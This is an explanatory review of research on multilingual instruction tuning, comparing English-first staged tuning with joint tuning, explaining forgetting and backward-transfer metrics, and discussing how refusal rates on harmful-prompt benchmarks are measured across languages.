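# Language order in multilingual instruction tuning: forgetting, transfer and refusals

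## Instruction tuning in many languages, and how forgetting is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers usually build one in two broad steps. In pretraining, they train the network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each next word or piece of a word. The resulting base model can write fluently, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as in an exam paper. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses so that it learns to answer. The good responses often include refusals of harmful requests, so this step affects both how helpful the model is and what it declines to do.

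A developer who wants such a model to work in many languages has to decide on an order. They can tune on English first and other languages later, on every language at once, or mostly on English with a small share of other languages. The order matters because all the languages share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Tuning in Thai can therefore improve or worsen the model's answers in English.

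### Why both steps lean towards English

Pretraining text comes largely from the web, where 49.5% of websites were in English in mid-August 2026, compared with 6.0% in Spanish and 5.9% in German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). These figures are only a rough guide to training data, because W3Techs counts websites rather than words, and developers filter web text and choose their own mixture. Common Crawl, whose public archive of web pages is a standard source of pretraining data, started a project in December 2024 to address what it calls the "overrepresentation of English-language content". Some developers' mixtures contain a much larger share of English than the web does. Only 5% of the pretraining data for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (weights), was multilingual, according to *Exploring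 Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues, 2024).

Instruction-tuning data also lean towards English. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) describe the available datasets as "overwhelmingly English-centric". They set out to build a collection in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian that companies could use commercially. They rejected 45 of 59 candidate datasets, either over licensing or because some of the answers came from a proprietary model whose terms forbid training competitors. They translated English examples where translation was good enough, and generated new material in each language for everyday conversation and safety, where it was not. Two annotators with university-level command of the language then graded a sample from most of the datasets. The collection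 holds 502,818 pairs, about 31% in English and about 17% in each of the other four languages. All five are European languages with plenty of text and trained linguists, and a similar project in Irish or Tagalog would start with much less of both.

### One run or several

Joint tuning mixes the instruction pairs of all languages in a single run. Training updates the weights once per small batch of examples. A batch may contain English, Hindi and Swahili, and the update is then a compromise among them. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) combined Alpaca, an English instruction set, with machine translations of it and tuned on the whole set. Tuning on a mostly English mixture with a small share of other languages is also joint tuning.

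Staged tuning trains one model in successive runs, each on different languages. If the first run is in English, the second includes none of those English examples. Each update in the second run reduces the error on the current languages, but the training objective doesn't measure its effect on English. English scores may hold or even rise if the updates change the shared weights in ways that also suit English. Otherwise they fall, which is called forgetting, or "catastrophic forgetting" in the machine-learning literature. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) attribute forgetting to the weight updates made while a model learns new tasks.

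English usually comes first, as in the two-stage study by Aggarwal and colleagues, but the method doesn't require it. *Question Translation Training for Better Multilingual Reasoning* (2024) puts English last when training models on mathematical problems. The first stage aligns how the model handles questions across languages, and the model then trains on English instruction data. If some multilingual instruction data exist, the model trains on those before the English data. A compromise between one run and several is to add one language per stage while keeping all the earlier languages in the mixture, as a reference model in *Cross-lingual Continual Learning* (M'hamdi, Ren and May, 2022) does. This avoids a second stage without the earlier languages' data, but it requires storing all the data and training on it again.

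A developer who had all the data would probably start with joint tuning, which Aggarwal and colleagues call "the most natural method". Most developers don't have it, and start from a published instruct model, which its maker has already tuned, mostly in English, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The maker releases the weights but not the tuning data. Aggarwal and colleagues give Mistral-7B-Instruct as their example, and Luo and colleagues make the same point about the chat version of Llama, ChatGPT and Claude 2. Anyone who adds Indonesian to such a model is running a second stage of tuning.

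The developer could go back to the base model and tune it on all the languages together, but would then lose the maker's English tuning and safety training and have to pay to replace both. Tuning in stages can also have practical causes. Data for a new language may arrive a year after the first release, and M'hamdi and colleagues note that privacy or storage limits can prevent a developer from holding every language's data at the same time. Aggarwal and colleagues rule out methods that keep the old model's weights on the graphics processor beside the new ones during the second stage, because two sets of parameters take up too much memory.

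Developers also choose how much of the model a run may alter. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a layer that computed θ₀x from its input x now computes θ₀x + θ_Bθ_Ax, and training changes only the two thin matrices θ_A and θ_B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and an added pair of rank 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The added term also changes the layer's output for English inputs, so freezing θ₀ does not by itself protect the model's performance in English.

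### The score matrix

Measuring whether a later stage harmed an earlier language requires scores from more than one point in training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out a scheme that much later work follows. They had image classifiers in mind, but the scheme carries over directly if each task is a language. After every stage, the experimenter tests the model on all the languages, including those it has not yet trained on, and records the scores as a row of a matrix, where R(i,j) is the score on language j after stage i. With T stages and one language per stage, two summaries can be computed from this matrix.

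Average final score = [R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)] / T

Backward transfer = [(R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1))] / (T − 1)

The average final score is the mean of the last row. Backward transfer is the change in a language's score from just after its own stage to the end of training, averaged over every language except the last, which has no later training. A positive value means that later training helped the earlier languages on average, and a large negative value means forgetting.

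As an invented example of the arithmetic, suppose a developer tunes a model on English and then on Swahili, and separately tunes a copy of the same base model on both languages together. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Invented scores | English | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged tuning, after stage 1 (English) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Staged tuning, after stage 2 (Swahili) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.485 |
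| Joint tuning, at the end | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Staged tuning's average final score is only 0.005 higher, a gap that a different random seed could easily produce. But the staged model is 0.04 worse in English and 0.05 better in Swahili, so which model is preferable depends on who will use it. M'hamdi and colleagues list uneven final scores across languages as a problem in its own right.

Backward transfer in the example is 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08. The joint model has no backward transfer score because it trained in one stage and has no earlier score to compare with. Its English score is still 0.04 below that of English-only tuning, so half of the staged model's loss also occurs when the two languages train together, and the two methods differ in English by only 0.04. Backward transfer measures change within a staged run, so it cannot settle which method a developer should use. That comparison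 requires final scores in each language, from runs that used about the same amount of computation.

The more languages an average covers, the more easily it can hide a large loss in one of them. If the English score falls by 0.30 while the scores in nine other languages each rise by 0.05, the average over all ten rises by 0.015.

Published studies compute forgetting in different ways. M'hamdi and colleagues subtract the current score from the language's best score at any earlier stage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that English scores 0.60 after its own stage, rises to 0.64 after a German stage and drops to 0.55 after a Thai one. Their method gives a loss of 0.09, whereas measuring from English's own stage gives 0.05. They also write the two indices in the opposite order, which can confuse anyone comparing formulas. Luo and colleagues express the loss as a percentage of the starting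 model's score and average it over the stages. A percentage makes the same absolute fall look much larger in a weak language. For example, a fall of 0.08 is 13% of a score of 0.60 but 40% of a score of 0.20.

The matrix also helps measure cross-lingual transfer, the improvement in one language caused by training in another, but this requires an extra reference score. Most of Swahili's rise from 0.20 to 0.45 in the example is not evidence of transfer, because the model was training on Swahili at the time. To isolate the English stage's contribution, M'hamdi and colleagues compare the staged model with one tuned only on the later language. If Swahili-only tuning reached 0.38, the English stage would have added 0.07.

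A stage often covers ten or more languages, so the matrix has more columns than rows. Authors tend to report two averages, English ability and multilingual ability, which generally come from different tests. Aggarwal and colleagues, for instance, measure English with tests of instruction following, multiple-choice knowledge, common sense and summarisation, and other languages mainly with question answering and summarisation, some of it scored by word overlap. A score of 0.35 on both averages therefore doesn't mean a model is equally able in English and in other languages. Each average can still be compared over time, or between two models on the same tests.

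### Languages with little data

Much of the concern about forgetting is about low-resource languages, a term that researchers use loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use it and found no shared definition. In some papers it refers to a shortage of data, and in others to few speakers, few linguists or researchers, missing software, or political and economic neglect. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data. The number of speakers is a poor measure of this, since millions of people speak Quechua and it still lacks the material needed for high-performing systems.

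The two quantities that matter most for tuning in a language are how much of its text was in the pretraining data and how many instruction pairs exist in it. A low-resource language is short of both. The label is partly relative to the model, because a language that is scarce in one developer's pretraining data may be well represented in another's. A shortage of pretraining text is harder to fix during tuning, because a few thousand translated instruction pairs can show a model what an answer looks like but contain little of the language itself.

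### Refusals and how to count them

Forgetting can affect a model's behaviour as well as its abilities, including its refusals, which are responses that decline to do what the user asked. Testers measure refusals by giving the model a fixed list of harmful requests. The share it answers is the compliance rate, and a higher rate is worse.

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested tuned models with SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 harmful English prompts on 44 topics, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. They translated the list into eight languages with Google Translate, because language models often refused to translate such prompts, and native speakers reviewed and corrected the translations. They tested each model in English and in the language it was tuned in. A translation model turned the non-English answers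 back into English, and another model, trained as a rater, judged whether each answer complied. They argue that translation errors rarely change a yes-or-no verdict. That is plausible for fluent answers but less certain for garbled ones, which are more likely in the languages where models are weakest.

A low compliance rate is also ambiguous. A model scores zero if it refuses everything, and it can score low if it writes a language such as Irish too poorly to give usable instructions for a crime. To detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, testers also need to measure compliance with ordinary requests. Hawkins and colleagues do this by applying the same rater to answers to TinyAlpacaEval, a short list of such requests. If compliance with harmful prompts falls after tuning while compliance with ordinary ones holds, the model has become more careful. If both fall, it may have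 become worse at answering.

The score matrix, with one row per stage and one column per language, can hold compliance rates as well as test scores. A rise in compliance after a later stage, rather than a drop, means the model has lost refusals. Each language needs its own column because a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language.

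## English first, other languages second

The case for starting in English is that much of what a model learns from instruction data isn't specific to one language. Working out what a user wants, finding an answer in a passage and keeping to a requested format are skills a model can learn in English, where developers have the most and best examples. If those skills carry over, a later training stage in Korean or Arabic only has to get the model to use them in that language, and a few thousand translated examples might be enough for that.

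Some earlier results make this plausible. *English is Not All You Need* (2026), a study of multilingual data in post-training, cites experiments in which models tuned only on English followed instructions in other languages. It also cites evidence that English is not always the language whose training transfers best, so the argument for English depends mainly on how much good English data exists. Starting with English also saves training, because one English stage can serve as the starting point for any number of languages. A developer who adds Korean later needs to run only the Korean stage.

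A model trained on English and Korean together can also learn a skill from the English examples and apply it in Korean. Transfer is therefore a reason to include English data, but it is a reason to train on English first only if the order matters when the data are the same. Two groups have tested some version of this.

### Alpaca, then MultiAlpaca

Aggarwal and colleagues (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) tuned two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, first on Alpaca and then on MultiAlpaca. A model generated Alpaca from a set of examples called seed tasks. MultiAlpaca's creators translated those seed tasks into 11 languages and collected answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The languages, in equal shares, are French, Arabic, German, Spanish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. Both stages cover similar kinds of task because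 they share seed tasks, but a given Thai example may not have an English counterpart.

Both stages updated all the weights, with four passes over the data, batches of 16 examples and a learning rate of one millionth. A MultiAlpaca run took about four hours on four A100 graphics processors. The group repeated the design with OpenOrca, another English instruction set, followed by MOpenOrca, which they made by translating 50,000 OpenOrca examples into the same 11 languages. Training on the resulting 550,000 examples took about 12 hours. For comparison, they trained the same base models in a single run on a mixture of the English and multilingual data.

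Five tests make up the English average. IFEval has about 500 instructions that a program can check, such as mentioning a keyword three times. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare the model's answers to 800 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects and HellaSwag tests common sense, both with multiple-choice questions. The English part of XLSum tests summarisation. The multilingual average covers two tests of answering questions about a passage (MLQA and XQuAD), XLSum in other languages, and Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU.

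The second stage did what its designers hoped. On the four English tests other than XLSum, Mistral's average rose from 0.404 after Alpaca to 0.436 after MultiAlpaca, and Llama's from 0.291 to 0.311. On MLQA, XLSum and XQuAD together, Mistral rose from 0.177 to 0.317 and Llama from 0.352 to 0.456. (English fell sharply when the first stage used a different kind of data, as with the published instruct versions of both models.)

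Scores also rose in some languages that neither stage included. Mistral's XQuAD score rose from 0.224 to 0.670 in Hindi and from 0.418 to 0.679 in Romanian. In Thai, one of the 11 tuning languages, it rose only from 0.185 to 0.385. This fits the idea that the second stage mostly taught a general habit, perhaps answering briefly in the language of the passage, on top of a skill the model already had.

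### The same data in one run

On the combined score, which is the mean of the English and multilingual averages, staged tuning beat the mixture by 0.355 to 0.325 for Mistral and by 0.346 to 0.312 for Llama. Figures with only two decimals in this table are calculated from the other two of these three scores.

| Data | Model | Method | English | Other languages | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
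| Alpaca, MultiAlpaca | Mistral-7B | Staged | 0.371 | 0.34 | 0.355 |
| | | Mixture | 0.371 | 0.28 | 0.325 |
| | Llama-3-8B | Staged | 0.265 | 0.43 | 0.346 |
| | | Mixture | 0.335 | 0.29 | 0.312 |
| OpenOrca, MOpenOrca | Mistral-7B | Staged | 0.413 | 0.331 | 0.37 |
| | | Mixture | 0.202 | 0.169 | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3-8B | Staged | 0.356 | 0.376 | 0.37 |
| | | Mixture | 0.255 | 0.178 | 0.22 |

With the Alpaca data, staging gained nothing in English. Mistral's English averages tied, and the Llama model trained on the mixture scored 0.07 higher than the staged one. The staged models' entire combined lead comes from other languages, mostly from XQuAD. If the purpose of the English stage were to build a stronger English model and then extend it, one would expect a gain in English too.

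Llama also scored slightly below chance on MMLU, with 0.231 after Alpaca and 0.242 after MultiAlpaca, when guessing among the four options gives 0.25. The same base model scored 0.579 after OpenOrca and 0.570 after MultiAlpaca without an English stage. Alpaca is unlikely to have erased Llama's knowledge of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a fault in that run or its scoring seems the better explanation. If the staged model had scored 0.57 on MMLU, its English average would have been about 0.33, level with the mixture. The Llama comparison in English is therefore weak evidence for either method.

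The averages also combine measures that don't share a scale. Random guessing scores 0.25 on MMLU and about 0 on XQuAD, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, while AlpacaEval gives a win rate. XLSum scores rarely exceed 0.13, so even doubling one hardly changes the mean, whereas XQuAD scores can change by half a point. In the OpenOrca comparison, XQuAD alone accounts for about 89% of Mistral's multilingual lead over the mixture and 56% of Llama's.

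Adding or dropping a test can change whether an average score rises or falls. An earlier version of the study, *Exploring Continual Fine-Tuning for Enhancing Language Ability in Large Language Model* (2024), averaged only four English tests, and Mistral's average fell from 0.504 to 0.487 during the MOpenOrca stage. The later version adds English summarisation, on which Mistral improved from 0.02 to 0.12, so the average rises from 0.407 to 0.413.

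In the OpenOrca comparison, staged training had much higher combined scores than the mixture for both models, and it also led in English. The gap may be too large for training order alone to explain. Mistral's English average was 0.407 after OpenOrca alone and 0.202 after training on the same kind of data mixed with other languages. Its XQuAD score was 0.556 after OpenOrca alone, 0.643 after both stages and 0.071 after the mixture. Adding other languages to a mixture can reduce English performance somewhat, but it should not normally halve the English average, and it should improve scores on a multilingual question-answering test. A learning rate or training length that suited the staged runs but not the mixture could produce this pattern. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing resources kept them from trying longer schedules or a wider range of settings.

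They report no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. A lead of about 0.03 on the Alpaca data, from one run per method, could shrink or vanish with a different seed. Other comparisons favor mixing. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, found that mixing gave a better balance than sequential training when they taught a small model to reason in the user's language, and *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) reports the same preference in pretraining.

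### The order reversed

If English-first is the better order, reversing it should give worse results. In an appendix, Aggarwal and colleagues tune the same base models on the multilingual set and then on its English counterpart. They conclude that the English stage causes a "drastic drop" in multilingual ability. The table compares these reversed runs with the English-first runs by their mean score on MLQA, XLSum and XQuAD, the three multilingual tests common to both.

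| Data and model | English first: after stage 1 | after stage 2 | Multilingual first: after stage 1 | after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca sets, Mistral-7B | 0.177 | 0.317 | 0.088 | 0.116 |
| Alpaca sets, Llama-3-8B | 0.352 | 0.456 | 0.157 | 0.134 |
| OpenOrca sets, Mistral-7B | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.127 | 0.137 |
| OpenOrca sets, Llama-3-8B | 0.306 | 0.330 | 0.047 | 0.000 |

The final scores favour English first by a wide margin in every row, but the English stage didn't cause most of the gap. In the reversed runs, multilingual ability was already low after the multilingual stage, before the models had seen any English instructions. The English stage then raised it slightly in both Mistral runs, lowered it by 0.023 in one Llama run, and lowered it from 0.047 to zero in the other, which used the OpenOrca sets. The scores changed little between the stages in the other three runs, so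 "drastic drop" fairly describes their distance from the English-first result but not forgetting.

The reversed test therefore offers little evidence that English tuning erases other languages. It might still support the idea that English should come first, because the models seem to have learned little from the multilingual data without an earlier English stage. Llama's XQuAD score was 0.586 after Alpaca and 0.737 after Alpaca then MultiAlpaca, but only 0.058 after MultiAlpaca alone. On this reading, the English stage taught the model how to answer such questions, and the multilingual stage could then extend that skill.

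It is odd, though, that tuning on English alone produces much better scores in Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese than tuning on 11 other languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Vietnamese. MultiAlpaca contains a capable model's answers to the same kinds of task as Alpaca. The reversed runs also have suspicious numbers. In the last row, Llama scores zero on all three tests, even though the same model scored 0.540 on MMLU and 0.590 on HellaSwag. Llama's final scores on IFEval, MMLU and HellaSwag are also identical to three decimals (0.340, 0.540 and 0.590) for the Alpaca and OpenOrca sets, which is very unlikely for two models trained on different data. Someone may have copied a row by mistake.

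Reversing the order has mixed effects in English. On the four shared tests, Mistral's final score is 0.336 with English last and 0.436 with English first, while Llama's is 0.384 with English last and 0.311 with English first. Llama's difference is due to its near-chance MMLU score after Alpaca, since the reversed model scored 0.540 on that test.

### One target language at a time

*From English to Second Language Mastery* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests a more elaborate version of the same order, called cross-lingual continued instruction tuning (X-CIT), and builds a separate model for each target language. The method is based on Noam Chomsky's theory that all human languages share a set of principles and differ in a limited number of parameters. By analogy, the English stage teaches the principles and the later stage adjusts the parameters. The experiments measure whether the method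 works and don't test the theory.

The first stage tunes Llama-2-7B on 52,000 English Alpaca pairs. The second stage continues in Chinese, Spanish, Italian, Korean or Arabic, with two kinds of example built from the same translated data. One kind is an ordinary pair in the target language, included so that the finished model can answer directly, without going through English first. The other is a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model receives an instruction in, for instance, Chinese, restates it in English and answers in English. In the second turn, it gives the answer in Chinese. The conversation makes the link between the English and Chinese versions explicit, unlike separate English and Chinese pairs.

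To simulate a language with little data, Wu and colleagues used only 10% of the translated pairs, about 5,200 per language. They drew three such samples and report the mean and standard deviation. The English stage ran only once, so the standard deviation reflects the choice of translated examples, not the randomness of the whole process.

The full method adds a self-paced schedule, in which training starts with examples that the model finds easy. The measure of difficulty is the loss, which is high when the model gives the reference answer a low probability. At each step the algorithm keeps the examples whose loss is below a threshold λ and skips the rest. With L as the average loss at the start and N as the number of passes over the data, the basic rule is:

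Starting threshold: λ = L / N

After each pass: λ becomes λ × N^(1/N)

The threshold rises from L/N to L over N passes. With four passes it grows by a factor of about 1.41 each time, so it is 0.25L, 0.35L, 0.50L and 0.71L in successive passes. When the starting losses vary little between examples, as they tend to in Korean and Arabic, the algorithm raises the threshold more slowly and may start it higher. Training uses all the examples during a short warm-up, then 11.2% of them in the rest of the first pass and 48.3%, 71.9% and 89.5% in the later passes.

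The scores below are percentages, averaged over five tasks: reading comprehension, translation into English, translation out of English, factual questions about places, and factual questions about well-known people.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | Chinese | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.53 | 24.34 | 29.99 | 18.24 | 5.65 | 20.35 |
| English only | 21.88 | 39.83 | 45.85 | 22.03 | 10.60 | 28.04 |
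| Target language only, 52,000 pairs | 29.67 | 50.78 | 52.55 | 28.81 | 15.00 | 35.36 |
| English mixed with 5,200 target pairs | 32.26 | 52.82 | 53.50 | 28.37 | 14.46 | 36.28 |
| English, then a plain second stage | 31.06 | 51.76 | 50.61 | 28.36 | 15.19 | 35.39 |
| English, then X-CIT data | 32.73 | 53.41 | 53.81 | 29.95 | 16.22 | 37.22 |
| The same with the self-paced schedule | 33.92 | 54.88 | 55.57 | 30.28 | 16.58 | 38.25 |

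Wu and colleagues claim an average improvement of 1.97% over the strongest alternative, which is the difference in percentage points between the last row and the mixture. The full method leads in all five languages, by 1.7 to 2.1 points in the four best-supported ones and by the same order of magnitude in Arabic.

The plain second stage, which is the row to compare with the Aggarwal study, scores 0.89 points below the mixture. The standard deviations are 0.19 and 0.05, so the gap is probably not due to which examples were sampled. It comes almost entirely from translation into English, where the plain staged models score 20.64 and the mixture 25.67. On reading comprehension, the plain staged models are 1.23 points ahead. The plain second stage still included 10% of the English pairs. An ablation (a run with one component removed) was closer to pure staged tuning, training on English first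 and then on only the 5,200 target-language pairs. It averaged 33.38 on a single sample.

Still, the table has good evidence that English skill carries over. Plain staged tuning with 5,200 target-language pairs scores 35.39, about the same as the 35.36 from tuning on 52,000 target-language pairs without English. English data can evidently replace nine tenths of the translated data. But the mixture does slightly better with the same 5,200 target-language pairs, so a developer can use either method to cut the translated data by this much.

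English tuning lowered the average reading comprehension score from 46.06 to 28.35, and the Chinese score from 57.39 to 13.95. The English-only row still has a higher overall average than the untuned model, mainly because of the questions about people, which ask for years of birth and death. Wu and colleagues note that the English-tuned model often replied in English, and a year is the same in either language. They exclude these results from their comparisons. After the plain second stage, reading comprehension rose to 66.08. A few thousand examples are very unlikely to have taught the model to read Chinese, so the second stage probably taught it which language to answer in, and perhaps how short the answer should be.

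### What the ablations isolate

The X-CIT study tests order most directly by comparing two models trained on the same data. One trains on the English pairs, target-language pairs and two-turn conversations together, and the other trains on English first and the rest afterwards. The staged model averaged 37.54 and the mixed model 35.77. Staging led on all five tasks, by margins from 0.2 points on places to 4.2 points on translation out of English. This is better evidence for English first than the Aggarwal comparison because it holds across five languages and every task, but it uses only one of the three data samples. It is also weak evidence about ordinary data, because mixed training scored higher without the two-turn conversations.

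Training in stages saves time when a developer wants a separate model for each language. Wu and colleagues needed about 40 hours for five languages this way: 20 hours on eight V100 processors to train on English once, then about four hours for each language. Mixed training took about 120 hours because they repeated the English data for every language. A developer who wants one model for all five languages would mix all the data in a single run and avoid most of that repetition.

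Removing either kind of second-stage data lowers the average by about the same amount, from 37.54 to 33.38 without the two-turn conversations and to 33.25 without the ordinary target-language pairs. Each removal also halves the number of second-stage examples, so some of the drop may come from less training. A fairer test replaces the conversations with an existing format, PLUG, in which the model gives an English version of the instruction, an English answer and a target-language answer in a single turn. The average is then 35.68, which suggests that splitting the exchange into two turns helps.

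The self-paced schedule added about one point to X-CIT on average, but adding it to plain staging in Arabic lowered the average from 15.19 to 14.72. It also didn't help when GPT-4 compared open-ended answers in pairs. In those comparisons, X-CIT without the schedule had a win rate that exceeded its loss rate by 37.4 points against the mixture and 35.2 points against plain staging. Wu and colleagues suspected that the self-paced version had skipped too many hard examples, so they trained it in Arabic for eight passes instead of four. It then won 73% of comparisons with the mixture and lost 6%, although the extra training gave it an advantage.

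More translated data did not always help. Plain staging reached its best average with 1% of the translated pairs, or about 520 examples, and the mixture didn't improve as the share grew, but X-CIT kept improving up to the full set. If the second stage mainly switches the language of the answers, a few hundred examples may give most of the benefit, and further gains would need data that teach something else, such as how the two languages correspond.

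Plain staging beat the mixture in the two languages where pretraining text was scarcest, by 15.19 to 14.46 in Arabic and by 10.18 to 8.11 in Hindi (one sample). Arabic was under 0.05% of Llama-2's pretraining data or absent from it, and the developer's description of those data doesn't list Hindi. Plain staging tied in Korean and lost in Chinese, Spanish, Italian and Japanese. Both models scored too low in Arabic and Hindi to be much use to a speaker, and the Hindi lead comes mainly from reading comprehension, where plain staging scored 22.61 and the mixture 11.76.

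After the second stage, Wu and colleagues tested English only through translation into English, so they can't show how much English skill the model lost. This is a large gap because the first stage exists to build that skill.

Further experiments skipped the English stage and used newer models that already handle English well. For Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic, the untuned model scored 40.95, plain continued tuning 39.86 and the full method 46.10. Qwen2.5 models, which already had more multilingual training, gained much less. In Arabic, the full method raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 39.38 to 40.52 and the 14-billion one from 45.94 to 46.20, the latter gain being smaller than the standard deviation of 0.33. Plain continued tuning lowered the scores of both. For a model that is already competent in the target language, a short second stage on translated data may therefore do more harm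 than good.

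## All languages in one run

Joint tuning trains on every language until the end, so English doesn't drop out of the training objective as it does in a second stage. If an update that improves Thai makes the English answers worse, the loss on the next English examples rises, and later updates undo some of the damage. The developer also doesn't have to guess which language should come first.

### The joint loss

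For a single training pair, the loss is −log P(y | x, θ), where x is the instruction, y the reference answer and θ the model's weights. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CC-TUNING*, write the objective of joint tuning as the average of this loss over all the pairs. Grouping the pairs by language turns that average into a weighted sum:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_K L_K(θ)

L₁ is the average loss on the pairs in the first language and w₁ is that language's share of all the pairs, so the K weights add up to 1. Each update moves θ in the direction that lowers the sum fastest. Training settles where no small change lowers the sum, although some changes could still lower the loss for some languages by raising it for others. The second stage of staged tuning uses the same formula with the English weight set to zero.

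When an update helps one language and hurts another, whether training favours it depends on each language's weight in the loss. The Multi-SFT collection, for instance, is about 31% English and 17% Italian. Suppose an update would lower the English loss by 0.02, raise the Italian loss by 0.03 and leave the other three languages unchanged. The weighted sum would change by 0.31 × (−0.02) + 0.17 × 0.03 = −0.0011, so training would favour the update even though the Italian loss rises by more than the English loss falls. With equal weights of 0.2, the sum would rise by 0.002 and training would disfavour the update. A developer can change the weights without collecting any data by sampling some languages more often.

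Rare languages get less protection than the formula suggests, because each update uses one small batch rather than the whole sum. If 1% of the pairs are in Swahili and a batch holds 16, about 85% of batches contain no Swahili. Swahili still appears every few updates, whereas it would be absent throughout a second stage that left it out. Mofakhami and colleagues make the balance more even by fixing the proportions of their data sources within each batch.

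### Six languages, together or in turn

In 2022, M'hamdi and colleagues published the clearest early comparison of joint and staged training. They trained multilingual BERT, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it, on requests to a digital assistant in English, German, French, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. For each request, the model had to choose the user's intent from 117 options, such as setting an alarm, and tag the words that give details, such as the time.

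In the staged runs, the model trained on one language after another, with no measures to keep it from forgetting the earlier ones. The scores below were measured at the end of training and averaged over all six languages. For the two sequential methods, they are also averaged over several language orders.

| Training | Choosing the intent (accuracy, %) | Tagging the details (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
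| One language after another | 91.06 | 69.37 |
| A separate model for each language | 93.40 | 73.90 |
| One language added per stage, earlier data kept | 94.16 | 74.88 |
| All six languages in one run | 94.25 | 76.34 |

Joint training scored best on both tasks, and plain sequential training scored worst. The sequential model did worse than even six separate models, so it lost more by forgetting than it gained from earlier languages. Forgetting, measured as the drop from each language's best earlier score, averaged 2.93 points on intents with sequential training and 0.11 when the earlier data stayed in the mixture.

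These were classification and tagging tasks, so the result applies only loosely to instruction tuning. A model that picks from a fixed list can't answer in the wrong language or write a fluent but useless reply. The data were also unusually even, with English supplying 21% of the training sentences and Thai, the smallest set, 15%. The experiment therefore shows that joint training protects languages with similar shares, but it didn't test a language with a share of 1%.

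### Alpaca in nine languages

Chen and colleagues extended the question to instruction tuning, but they compared joint tuning with separate models, not with staged runs. They used the 52,000 English Alpaca pairs and translations into Bulgarian, Czech, Chinese, German, Finnish, French, Russian and Spanish. If tuning on one language takes compute C, nine separate models take 9C, and so does one model tuned on all nine sets. They also tried two options that took only C. One was an English-tuned model that had to answer in every language. The other was a model tuned on a "downsampled" mixture, a random sample of the multilingual data as large as one language's set.

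Native speakers translated 50 test prompts into each test language. GPT-3.5 graded each answer from 1 to 3, for a maximum score of 150 per language, and a program set the grade to 0 if the answer was in a different language from the prompt. Human graders scored 600 of the answers, and their scores for each system correlated with GPT-3.5's at 0.87 to 0.97, depending on the language.

With LoRA, joint tuning usually won. Chen and colleagues tested five base models of about 7 billion parameters in six languages and counted only two of the 30 cases in which the separate model was ahead, both with the original LLaMA, in Russian and Chinese. The scores printed in their chart put it ahead of the full mixture in eight cases, though four of those leads are under two points out of 150. Averaged over the five models, the same scores give this picture:

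| LoRA tuning | Cost | English | Spanish | French | Bulgarian | Russian | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 9C | 123.8 | 115.7 | 113.1 | 103.2 | 106.8 | 103.0 | 110.9 |
| Full mixture | 9C | 126.1 | 126.2 | 124.4 | 108.3 | 112.4 | 103.6 | 116.8 |
| Downsampled mixture | C | 122.6 | 122.3 | 120.5 | 102.9 | 108.2 | 99.8 | 112.7 |

The full mixture did slightly better in English than English-only tuning. The downsampled mixture lost about one point in English but beat the separate models on average, with a ninth of the compute. The English-tuned model, which used the same compute as the downsampled mixture, scored reasonably well in Spanish and French but did very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, and it was the most likely to answer in the wrong language. With 50 prompts per language, gaps of two or three points mean little, but the mixtures'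 lead in Spanish and French is larger than that.

Full fine-tuning gave a different result when Chen and colleagues ran it on BLOOM, a multilingual model that comes in several sizes. Separate models were generally better than the joint model at the smallest sizes and at 7 billion parameters. The joint model may have overfitted, since it saw nine versions of the same 52,000 tasks and full fine-tuning can change every weight to fit them. Overfitting could also explain why the downsampled mixture beat the full one in Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in the tuning data. Aggarwal and colleagues also used full fine-tuning for the mixture baseline that lost to their staged models, so the tuning method may explain part of the disagreement about mixing.

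*English is Not All You Need* reports 220 joint runs with full fine-tuning, on base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school arithmetic and API calling, in which the model turns a request into a correctly formatted command for another program. Each mixture had the same number of examples per language, translated from the same originals. Adding one other language to English raised the median score in that language by 8.4 points on arithmetic and 9.3 on API calling. It also raised the English score by 3.4 and 0.9 points, and the two-language model beat the English-only one on English tests in 75% of cases (95% confidence interval 60% to 86%). The arithmetic test has 250 problems per language, so 3.4 points is eight or nine problems. The two-language runs had twice as many examples, and each run made up to six passes over its data, so some of the English gain may come from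 longer training.

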